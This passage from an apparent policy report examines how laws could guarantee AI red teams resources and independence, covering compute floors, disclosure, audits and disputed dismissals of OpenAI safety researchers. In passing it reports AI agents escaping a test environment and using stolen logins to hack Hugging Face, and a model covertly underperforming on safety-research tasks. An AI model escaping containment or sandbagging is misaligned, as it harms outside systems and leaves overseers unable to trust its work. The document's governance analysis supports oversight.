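*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from cybersecurity. Attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether it is an AI model or ordinary software, and components that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. The paper draws on a review of 99 publications on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI publications described attacks on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system for weaknesses. None of the cyber publications described a red team exploiting an AI component.

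Some researchers oppose merging AI red teaming with cybersecurity. They argue that AI differs so much from ordinary software that it needs its own disclosure centres and bug-bounty programmes (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), and that cybersecurity's structures would hold back a field that is changing quickly. This is a good reason not to write cybersecurity's methods into AI law, but it doesn't justify leaving the software around an AI system untested, since attackers will target both.

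It is harder to decide who should test the whole system, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every product its customers will build. One interviewee who trained models complained of having no control over how customers later adapted and used them. A rule on scope should therefore require each company to test what it controls. The developer would test its model and its own products, and the recruitment firm would test its tool.

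### Pressure on the team

Documents rarely record pressure, but they do record some of the protections against it. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, these were scarce:

- Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, though its framework left unclear whether this officer makes the decisions or checks the people who do.
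- Seven scored zero for internal audit, and Microsoft's 50 per cent was the highest score.
- Nine scored 10 per cent or less for oversight by a committee of the board. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90 per cent.
- Anthropic and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for protecting staff who speak up, although SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because it had a whistleblowing policy but no commitment against retaliation.

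A company's score for protections does not prove whether anyone put pressure on its red team. OpenAI had one of the two best scores for board oversight, yet in October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons that the two sides dispute.

The interviews contain more direct evidence, though it mostly concerns outside testers. Companies usually require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Some contractors told Singh and colleagues that they had not reported a safety problem even to the company that hired them, because they feared that reporting it would bring it under the agreement and stop them from writing about it later.

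Payment can also distort testing by encouraging testers to produce many attacks that reveal little. Anthropic's researchers found that some crowdworkers the company paid to attack a model reused the same template to earn more, asking for an insulting term for one group after another.

### When red teaming becomes a performance

Some practitioners fear that red teaming has become "security theater", an exercise that looks reassuring but changes nothing. One interviewee with a background in cybersecurity said red teaming was close to a waste of time at companies with no process for passing the results back to developers. Singh and colleagues found that companies rarely told outside testers what they had done about the problems the testers found. One tester recalled developers mentioning possible changes to the safety filters and the content policy, but never learned whether they had made either.

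The developers may still have acted, as OpenAI did after testers got past the safeguards of an early DALL-E. But a tester who hears nothing back cannot point out that a fix is inadequate. The water-plant tester, for example, might have pointed out that the engineers' filter blocked only one disguise.

No company's published framework scored above 10 per cent for committing to use red-team findings in analysing how its models could cause harm. None set a clear numerical standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the company had weakened a promise about red teaming. In the earlier version, it said it would use red teaming to update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough. In the later one, it says only that it may update the case if monitoring after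 release makes this necessary.

Sinha and colleagues trace part of the problem to the lack of formal rules of engagement. In cybersecurity, the red team and its client agree on these rules before a test. They typically cover what the team may attack, which methods it may use and whom it must tell about its findings. Sinha and colleagues argue that such rules make the two sides accountable to each other, and that AI red teaming lacks them.

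The evidence for this is only suggestive. None of the 99 AI publications reported preparing with the client, but researchers may leave such paperwork out of their articles. OpenAI, for example, gives its testers instructions and a reporting format in advance. Still, a company that writes the terms alone can bind its testers without promising them anything, such as a reply to each serious finding. Formal rules also don't guarantee honesty. Singh and colleagues cite organisations that took vulnerable machines offline before a security test to avoid embarrassment.

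Companies also have good reasons for leaving some findings open. Developers can often repair ordinary software with a small code change, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. For more than ten years, researchers have studied images that fool image classifiers, with little progress. The practical remedy is often to change the software around the model, since retraining a large model because of one finding would be far too expensive. A single bad output may not justify a new policy either, so staff first look for similar cases and measure how often they occur. Even Majumdar and colleagues, who want red teaming to have consequences, accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies. An open finding is a sign of failure only if nobody has decided that it should stay open and recorded why.

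### What outsiders get to see

Companies often confirm that they test their models without revealing what they found. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon, Google and Meta the point for internal red teaming but not the point for reporting the adversarial testing behind their decisions to release a model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

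The Future of Life Institute found no mention of external testing before release for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The other five companies varied widely in how much control they kept:

- OpenAI named nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5. They needed its approval to publish findings from before the release, and it had the final say over what appeared in its own report.
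- Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators. Its staff took their data and analyses, rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports.
- Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review, which could lead to redactions.
- Z.ai told the institute that its evaluators could publish without approval once the model was out.

All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero for committing not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. The score measures what companies promise, not whether they suppress findings. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published a full report on GPT-5, for example. But evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have no assurance that it will agree to publication next time, and companies can withdraw their promises. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to letting external red teams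 test its safeguards. By August, xAI had dropped the commitment and said only that it might show such teams unredacted versions of its publications.

The main argument against compulsory disclosure is that it could make red teaming worse, because a company that has to publish its failures may test less often or choose tests that it expects to pass. Singh and colleagues take this risk seriously. The risk is greatest when the public sees the results. Confidential reports to an oversight body would cause less embarrassment, but a company that feared enforcement would still have a reason to avoid finding failures. The case for giving authorities some access became stronger in 2026, when AI agents under test broke into systems outside their developers' control.

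### What the four duties could fix

The four duties address four of the five failures: guaranteed resources address too little time or access, independence addresses pressure, a duty to respond addresses neglected findings, and disclosure addresses secrecy. None directly addresses the fifth, a narrow scope. More money pays for a wider search, but the red team still has to work out where to look. Disclosure could help if the company had to list what its red team did not attack, because an oversight body could then ask why nobody had tried the recruitment tool's database.

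Stelling and colleagues' scores offer a rough guide to how much regulation can achieve. On governance, which includes audit, board oversight and protection for staff, the median company scored 20 per cent, but one that copied the best existing provisions would score 75 per cent. For analysing and evaluating risk, the figures were 17 and 39 per cent. The researchers suggest that companies have failed to adopt existing governance practices, whereas some of the necessary methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. A law can require companies to set up internal audits, but it can't make them measure risks reliably where the methods haven't been developed.

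The four duties would therefore not fix weak methods. A team with poor attacks would use an extra month to run more of them, and an independent team would honestly report that those attacks had failed.

Experts would remain scarce too. Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that good red teaming needs people who understand AI models, people who know the subject and people who know the communities that might be harmed. One specialist in AI governance complained that suppliers were recruiting testers with no relevant training. If a law made every large developer hire virologists at once, the companies would compete for the same few people, perhaps drawing them away from public institutes. AI models can now generate attacks in bulk, but somebody still has to judge whether an answer about a virus is actually dangerous.

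A regulator can find out whether a red team is short of resources or does poor work by giving it a model with a known flaw. If the team misses the flaw in three weeks but finds it in six, it needs more time. If it still misses the flaw with ample time, computing power and access, the company needs better methods or different people.

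## Guaranteeing money, staff, time and computing power

Lawmakers can guarantee a red team's resources in four main ways. They can require the company to spend at least a set share of its research budget on red teaming, or to reserve a minimum share of its computing power for it. They can also set a minimum for every model, such as a number of days and testers, or require that resources be adequate, as the EU does in Measure 8.2 and Appendix 3.4 of the Code of Practice.

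| Design | Measure | Who can check it | How a company could comply without testing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending | Money for safety or red teaming as a percentage of the research budget | Financial auditors | Move existing salaries into the category; charge the red team a high internal price for computing |
| Share of computing power | Chip-hours for safety or red teaming as a percentage of all chip-hours | Technical auditors with access to usage logs | Relabel filters or ordinary research as safety work; supply old chips; run pointless jobs |
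| Minimum per model | Days, testers, computing power and model access before each release | An oversight body, from access logs, contracts and the testers' own accounts | Assign inexperienced staff; start the clock before the model works properly; call a new model an update |
| Adequacy standard | The fit between the resources and the risk | Experts at an oversight body, or auditors | Write a persuasive justification that considers only a narrow threat |

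Most recent proposals for floors concern computing power for safety work in general, which includes alignment research (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), filters that block misuse, and red teaming. Red teaming may be a small part of the total, so a company could meet a general safety floor with alignment experiments while its red team still had five people and three weeks. These proposals are the most detailed on how to set and check a floor, but a lawmaker who wants better red teaming would have to reserve part of any general floor for it.

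### The case for a number

In the water-plant case, the head of engineering had a release date to meet and granted two extra days instead of two weeks. Managers at rival companies are also tempted to cut testing short, because a company that tests for longer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Requiring every large developer to devote a minimum number of chip-hours or euros to testing removes much of that disadvantage. Inspectors can also check whether a company has met the minimum without judging the quality of its testing.

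Computing power is especially easy to count. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research when it began publishing measurements of its own development work in September 2026 (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites earlier work arguing that chip monitoring can verify rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. A requirement set as a share of a company's computing power also grows with the total. In Gan's scenario, that total doubles every six months, so a 5 per cent share doubles too, whereas a law that named a fixed amount would soon need amending.

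A minimum share of spending is easier to manipulate than a minimum share of computing power, but money can also pay for people's time, such as a virologist's. Financial auditors also know how to examine a research budget. In 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. However, companies set their own internal prices. If a company charges its red team three times what computing power costs, the recorded spending triples without the team getting any more computing power.

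### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems that might become more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded the team ten months later.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to that share. He writes that the team got its chips through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between quarters. According to Tech Brew, a technology news outlet, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

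Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem grew worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. Sources also said that when Ilya Sutskever, the other leader, withdrew from the team's work, it lost the only member with enough influence to secure computing power. A legal minimum would have given the team a claim to computing power that didn't depend on one person's influence.

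The pledge would have been hard to enforce, even in court. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could not have broken the pledge within ten months. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubled every six months, 20 per cent of the original amount would be only 1.25 per cent of the total after two years. Growth does not explain the reported shortfall, though, because the sources compared the team's allocation with what OpenAI had in July 2023.

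Legislators could avoid most of these problems by stating what the percentage is a share of, how often the company must reach it, and how to count older chips. The period matters particularly for red teams, because a minimum averaged over a year would let a company give its testers little computing power in the weeks before a release and make up the difference in a quiet month. The team also needs the right to use its reserved computing power without asking an executive who wants the same chips for a product.

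### Checking where the computing power goes

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a system for checking such claims, which it calls verified compute allocation disclosures. Its purpose is to slow the development of more capable AI, but the method would also suit a safety floor. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe four steps:

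1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, partly with AI and partly by hand. It also estimates how much of its computing power is idle.
3. It publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, together with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of, say, thirty randomly chosen projects that it has classed as not improving its models' capabilities.
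4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Measuring computing power in a common unit would prevent a company from overstating how much it gives a safety team by supplying old hardware, since an hour on a slow chip would count for less.

According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), an auditor must confirm that the recorded jobs are what the company claims and that the company has no hidden computing power. Hidden chips would undermine a required minimum for safety work as well as a limit on research, because leaving other work out of the records makes the safety share look larger. A company that used 6 of its 100 units of computing power for safety would miss an 8 per cent minimum, but if it hid 25 units of other work, it would appear to use 6 of 75, which is 8 per cent.

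Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail if companies were determined to get around it. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, an audit could easily detect that a company used 64 per cent for capabilities research when the law allowed 20, but could not reliably detect that it used 4 per cent for safety when it had to use 8. Enforcing a small minimum for safety therefore requires a more precise audit than enforcing a large cut in capabilities research.

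The thirty sample projects might also provide little information about red teaming. A project's chance of selection depends on how much computing power it uses, so a team that relies mainly on skilled people may never appear. If red teaming used 1 per cent of the computing power in its category, a sample of thirty would miss it about 74 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). To learn about the red team, an oversight body would have to ask for its records directly.

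Anthropic has offered to let outsiders do some of this checking. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor figures such as its use of computing power.

### One company, five percentages

Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure shows how much depends on definitions. Their imaginary company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, which makes its models more powerful, and 19 per cent for serving customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers whose conversations the company uses in training. Safeguard classifiers, the AI filters that check for misuse, take 4 per cent, research that does not improve capabilities takes another 4 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle.

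Suppose that a law requires the company to use 8 per cent of its computing power for safety. If classifiers count, the company complies exactly. If they don't, it has only half of what it needs. The total that the law chooses matters as well:

| Work counted as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and non-capabilities research | All computing power | 8 / 100 = 8.0% |
| Classifiers and non-capabilities research | All except idle chips | 8 / 93 ≈ 8.6% |
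| Non-capabilities research only | All computing power | 4 / 100 = 4.0% |
| Non-capabilities research only | All except idle chips | 4 / 93 ≈ 4.3% |
| Non-capabilities research only | Research only | 4 / 68 ≈ 5.9% |

The same chips do the same work in every row. None of the percentages measures how much of that work is red teaming, so the company could stop red teaming and still report 8 per cent.

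Real figures can cause the same confusion. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The share of all the company's computing power, which also serves customers, would be lower. That week may also not have been typical.

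Red teams exist partly to attack classifiers, so a floor meant to secure computing power for testing should count those attacks and leave out the everyday running of the classifiers. There is a reasonable argument for counting both, because classifiers prevent harm and a company might cut back on them if the floor ignored them. But their use rises with the number of customers, so a company could move towards its floor simply by selling more. Monitoring can also use a lot of computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring required about 20 per cent extra, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If a company added that much monitoring to everything it ran, monitoring would take a sixth of its total computing power (20 / 120), enough to meet a 15 per cent safety floor without any red teaming.

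Even correctly labelled computing power does not measure how much work gets done. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, but about 16 per cent in matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

### Proposals for larger shares

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes a minimum share of each company's computing power for safety research, which would start at about 5 per cent and might later rise to 25 per cent. The group thinks that regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because many projects mix the two and the company knows far more about them. Auditors would therefore check mainly whether the company had published the code and results. A company that passed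 off capabilities research as safety research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start low so that little would be lost even if companies misused the whole 5 per cent.

Requiring companies to publish their red teaming would be a poor way to stop them labelling other work as red teaming. A published method for extracting attack code from a model would help criminals until the company fixed the weakness, and perhaps afterwards if the method worked on other models. The red team would therefore have to report confidentially, so a company that mislabelled other work would no longer risk revealing it to competitors. But an inspector can recognise red teaming more easily than safety research in general, because the records should show who attacked which model and what happened.

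As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests having auditors confirm that the work concerns safety and estimate how much it would also improve the company's models. Regulators would adjust the floor in response. This would keep dangerous findings private, but auditors would have to make the difficult judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, calls for 25 per cent of computing power to go to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The percentage is based on nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 per cent of construction costs. The comparison is weak because much of that money presumably pays for physical barriers and emergency systems,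 which are closer to an AI model's safeguards than to its testing, and because a similar percentage of computing power would not necessarily provide similar protection. The post describes 25 per cent as too little but defends it as something companies might accept. The capability threshold is more useful to legislators than the percentage, since a minimum tied to capability would spare developers of weaker models.

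Other proposals limit capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety work. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. When they cut capabilities research to about 20 per cent in their sample disclosure, the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, while classifiers and non-capabilities research each rise from 4 to 11 per cent. Most of the freed computing power would therefore earn revenue, which makes the cap easier for companies to accept but does not guarantee red teams any resources.

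SB 27, a bill proposing a cap of this kind, reached the California legislature on 8 December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would, from April 2027, limit the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research. It would apply only to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

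Caps and floors both need a definition that companies cannot easily exploit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want one that still works when companies relabel their projects and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt work that speeds up progress. Regulators could apply the same principle to a safety floor by not counting doubtful projects. Some useful safety work would then not count toward the floor, but companies could still do it.

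### Where the computing power should come from

Guaranteeing a minimum amount of computing power means taking it from another use. Gan models the choice between taking it from customers and taking it from capabilities research. The model's imaginary company starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capabilities research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from being able to fully automate coding to outperforming top human experts. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that humans lose control of AI, while limiting both the delay to AI progress and the loss of services to customers.

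Taking computing power from capabilities research slows development, while taking it from customers leaves the development timetable unchanged. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the danger at each level. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will free up when it finishes.

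Which source is better depends mainly on what happens to those chips. If customers could use them all, their share would jump from 45 to 95 per cent at the end of the period. Delay would then do more harm, so the extra computing power for safety should come from customers. If customers could use none of them, delay would do much less harm, and capabilities research should contribute as well. In Gan's baseline, the two sources are equally good when customers would receive 63.5 per cent afterwards. A larger safety programme strengthens the case for taking computing power from capabilities research, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

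Customers in this baseline give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months. That allows a constant safety share of almost 15 per cent, up from 5. If more of the safety effort comes at the beginning, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent under a milder starting assumption. Gan took the main risk judgements from an example by the AI Futures Project and does not present the results as estimates of the real danger.

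The model also assumes that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Half of all safety learning continues without any dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share *s*, in per cent:

learning relative to a 5 per cent share = ½ + ½√(*s* / 5)

Doubling the share to 10 per cent increases learning by about 21 per cent. Raising it to 25 per cent, the figure in both proposals above, takes five times the original computing power and increases learning by about 62 per cent. Nobody has measured whether red teaming follows this curve. The gain might be smaller for a team that has run out of ideas, and much larger for one that lacks the chips for a promising automated attack.

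For a law on red teams, the model's greatest limitation is its assumption that the regulator can see how the company uses its computing power and can enforce the allocation. The model also gives the company no private aims, so the company never relabels a filter or supplies old chips. The advantage of starting early is more likely to hold in practice, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and finding a flaw during development gives the company more time to change the design. A floor that applied only in the last weeks before release would lose that advantage.

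### Floors in finance and corporate giving

South Korea has tried minimum ratios for security staff and spending. From 2011, its electronic finance rules called on financial firms to keep IT staff at 5 per cent or more of all employees, security staff at 5 per cent or more of IT staff, and security spending at 7 per cent or more of the IT budget. To meet the staffing ratios, a bank with 10,000 employees would need at least 500 IT staff, including at least 25 security staff. A firm that fell short of the ratios had to publish its reasons.

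An inspector can check those numbers against a payroll and a budget, but can learn little from them about whether the 25 people are any good. In January 2014, while the ratios applied, prosecutors announced that a contractor had stolen the data of about 20 million customers of three credit card companies. The theft depended on what the contractor could copy, which staffing ratios don't control. One case cannot show whether the rule reduced breaches overall. The budget ratio also lets a bank spend less on security whenever it cuts its IT budget.

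India provides better evidence on whether companies treat a required minimum as a maximum. Its Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above a certain size to spend at least 2 per cent of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) found that firms that had spent less than 2 per cent increased their spending, while large firms that had spent more reduced theirs. *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) also found that firms that had spent voluntarily cut back after the law. These firms spent more on advertising instead, which suggests that giving no longer helped them stand out once it was compulsory.

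AI companies might react less strongly. Executives have more reason to exceed a floor for red teaming than one for charity, because a red team protects the company's own product. But some companies present their testing as proof that they are more responsible than their rivals, and a common legal percentage would weaken that incentive to test. A floor would probably help most at companies that do very little testing. It could do harm at a company that already does more, if its finance department began to treat the excess as optional.

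### Minimums for each model

A minimum set as a share of a company's total research spending also works badly across companies of different sizes. Suppose two companies each release an equally dangerous model, and a serious red-team campaign costs €2 million. The larger company spends €5 billion a year on research and the smaller one €50 million. A floor of 1 per cent would make the larger company spend €50 million, twenty-five times the cost of the campaign, and the smaller one only €500,000, a quarter of the cost.

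A minimum for each model avoids this problem because it depends on how dangerous the model is, not how wealthy its developer is. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) urged NIST, the US standards agency, to ask outside evaluators what they need and then set minimum standards for the time, funding and computing power that developers give them. They offered the six months OpenAI spent evaluating GPT-4 before release as a rough guide to the time needed. They acknowledged that evaluators who rely on a company for resources may lose some independence, a problem that public or pooled funds could reduce.

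Legislators could likewise set minimum resources for internal red teams. These might include a number of working days, experts in each main danger, an amount of computing power, and access to a version of the model without its usual refusals. An oversight body could check most of these from the dates and permissions in the access logs.

The easiest way for a company to evade a minimum testing period is to include days the testers can't use, such as by counting days when the model is still changing or giving testers accounts that fail for a week. The rule should therefore count only days when the team has working access to a version close to the one for release, and the testers should confirm the total. It should also apply to updates that materially increase a model's abilities, or companies will have a reason to avoid calling anything a new model.

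A fixed minimum can still be wrong for a particular model. Twenty working days may be wasteful for a small improvement to a translation feature and far too short for a model that can run its own biology experiments. A minimum can also become outdated. An automated system may now do in hours what used to take a team weeks, which would make a staffing requirement expensive without making the search more thorough. For similar reasons, Ee and colleagues recommended that guidelines specify the outcomes of an evaluation and leave the methods open.

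### Making an adequacy standard testable

An adequacy standard adapts to all these differences, but a company can make it hard to enforce by defining the threat narrowly. For example, two testers may be enough to meet the standard if the company's plan considers only amateurs who type requests into the public website.

Regulators can make the standard for resources firmer by measuring a red team's results. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, who number in the hundreds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared its findings with those from bounties that ran between April and September. It declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. The goal specified no budget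 or number of staff, so a small team with good software could meet it. Anthropic chose the target and judged the result itself, but a regulator could use the same kind of comparison with independent judges.

The pattern of findings can also help show whether a team has had enough time. Suppose testers record 60 successful attacks and sort them into types, 12 of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new type at about 12 in 60, or 20 per cent. If every type had appeared more than once, the estimate would be close to zero. The estimate is rough because the method assumes that attacks arrive at random from a stable set of possibilities, while red teamers deliberately change their approach. A high estimate is still good evidence that the search ended too soon, but a low one may only mean that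 every tester had the same idea.

The most promising rule would require companies to give their red teams adequate resources and would set a presumptive minimum for each model. A company that provided less than the minimum would have to justify this to the oversight body. One that met the minimum would still have to provide more if the team's findings showed that it needed more, which would make companies less likely to treat the minimum as a ceiling. Publishing the share of a company's total computing power that goes to safety work would be more useful than requiring a minimum share, at least until auditors can measure small shares accurately and agree on what counts as safety work.

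A presumption of twenty working days would have required the company to explain why the water-plant team had only seventeen. Three more days would not have settled whether the team had enough time, because the tester had warned that other disguises would probably work. Under the adequacy standard, that warning would be evidence that the team needed the two weeks it had asked for.

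## Making the red team independent

Somebody at the water-plant company lowered the tester's rating from "high" to "medium" before senior managers read it. Two extra weeks would not have prevented this. The red team needed protection from the people whose launch it was threatening. Rules about who holds particular powers over the team are easier to enforce than a general order to keep it independent, because every company would reply that its team already is, and an inspector would have little to check.

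### Five powers over a red team

Anyone who can dismiss the head of a red team can influence its findings without discussing them. A rule could give the power of dismissal to a committee of the board and require written reasons. It should also cover demotion, pay cuts and the closure of the team, because a company could otherwise use these to pressure or remove the head without a formal dismissal.

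The red team's reporting line determines who can edit a finding before it reaches someone who can delay the release. The head of engineering should be able to comment on the team's report, since engineers may know why an attack would fail in practice, but those comments should go in a separate note beside the tester's original rating.

Pay can bias testers even if nobody tells them to go easy on a model. If they earn a bonus when a model ships on time, they lose money when a serious finding delays it. A law can ban such bonuses fairly easily, but company shares are harder to regulate. A delayed release may reduce the value of testers' shares, yet a company that offered its red team no shares might struggle to hire good people. A workable compromise would prohibit rewards tied to a particular release and let the board committee set the pay of the team's head.

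A company that chooses its own tests can also decide how to score them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, attempts the other 70 and completes 20. Its score is 20 per cent if refusals count as failures, 29 per cent if they are left out, and 50 per cent if they count as successes. OpenAI chose the cautious method and disclosed it, but no rule required it to do either. An independent red team should therefore control the scoring as well as the attacks, and should fix the scoring method before seeing the results.

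Rules that let testers speak to outsiders have to specify which outsiders. A company has good reasons to stop testers from publishing a working attack, weaker reasons to stop them from discussing it with an external evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, and hardly any reason to stop them from reporting it to an oversight body that must protect secrets by law. Many disputes will probably be about external evaluators, because a company that has invited its testers to talk to one may still disagree with them about how much they should say.

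### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that many of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

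OpenAI said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not identify the information in its statement.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to their open letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety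 and Security Committee and two advisory groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality policy for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce a reasonable policy more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which happened here, so a good rule has to work in either case.

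Several existing or proposed protections would have done little for the three researchers:

- A bar on dismissing the head of the red team would not have covered ordinary members of staff, and a rule confined to red teams might not have covered safety researchers at all.
- The Code of Practice's example of non-retaliation, in Measure 8.3, concerns people who inform the authorities, whereas METR is a private non-profit organisation.
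- California's law on advanced AI protects employees who manage serious risks when they report a danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to deal with it. Conversations with an external evaluator are not on that list.
- A direct line to a board committee helps only if staff can use it in time, and the researchers wrote their letter after they had lost their jobs.

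Two other protections would have been more relevant. The law could require a company that brings in an evaluator to write down beforehand what its staff may tell that evaluator. Korbak and OpenAI would then have had a written rule to refer to in their dispute. The law could also require someone outside the management line to review the evidence before a company dismisses a safety tester. OpenAI could have presented its findings to such a reviewer in confidence, and if they were sound, the dismissals would have gone ahead. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive offers stronger protection. Once a worker shows that they reported a breach through a recognised channel and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

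### Arrangements from least to most separate

The five powers can move away from the product managers one at a time, so independence is a matter of degree.

| Arrangement | Who selects the testers | Who pays them | Who chooses the tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team outside product development | An executive with no product to launch | The company | The team, within the executive's priorities | The chief executive controls both departments |
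| Team reporting to a board committee | The head, whom the committee appoints | The company, from a budget that the committee approves | The team | Directors meet rarely and know less than managers |
| Paid external evaluator | The company | The company | Both sides, by contract | The company can hire someone more lenient next time |
| Evaluator paid from a pooled fund | The fund | Several companies, through the fund | The evaluator, within the fund's standards | The company can still restrict access |
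| Officials inside the company | A public authority | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | The authority | Officials may lack expertise or grow too close to the company |

Moving the red team out of product development is the least disruptive change, and Measure 8.1 of the Code already recommends a similar structure. The team keeps its access to the model and daily contact with engineers. In the water-plant case, the head of engineering would have had to ask for an earlier finish instead of imposing one. But a chief executive determined to launch on time could overrule the chief risk officer as easily as the head of engineering overruled the team.

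A board committee would give the red team someone above the chief executive to report to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar structure for models that a company uses only internally. One body would oversee decisions to deploy such a model, and a separate team would help enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. Balesni, later one of the three dismissed researchers, co-wrote the paper. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to work inside AI companies first, perhaps without ever reaching the public. A red team that reported to the board only before a public launch would miss that period, so its right to report should begin before internal use.

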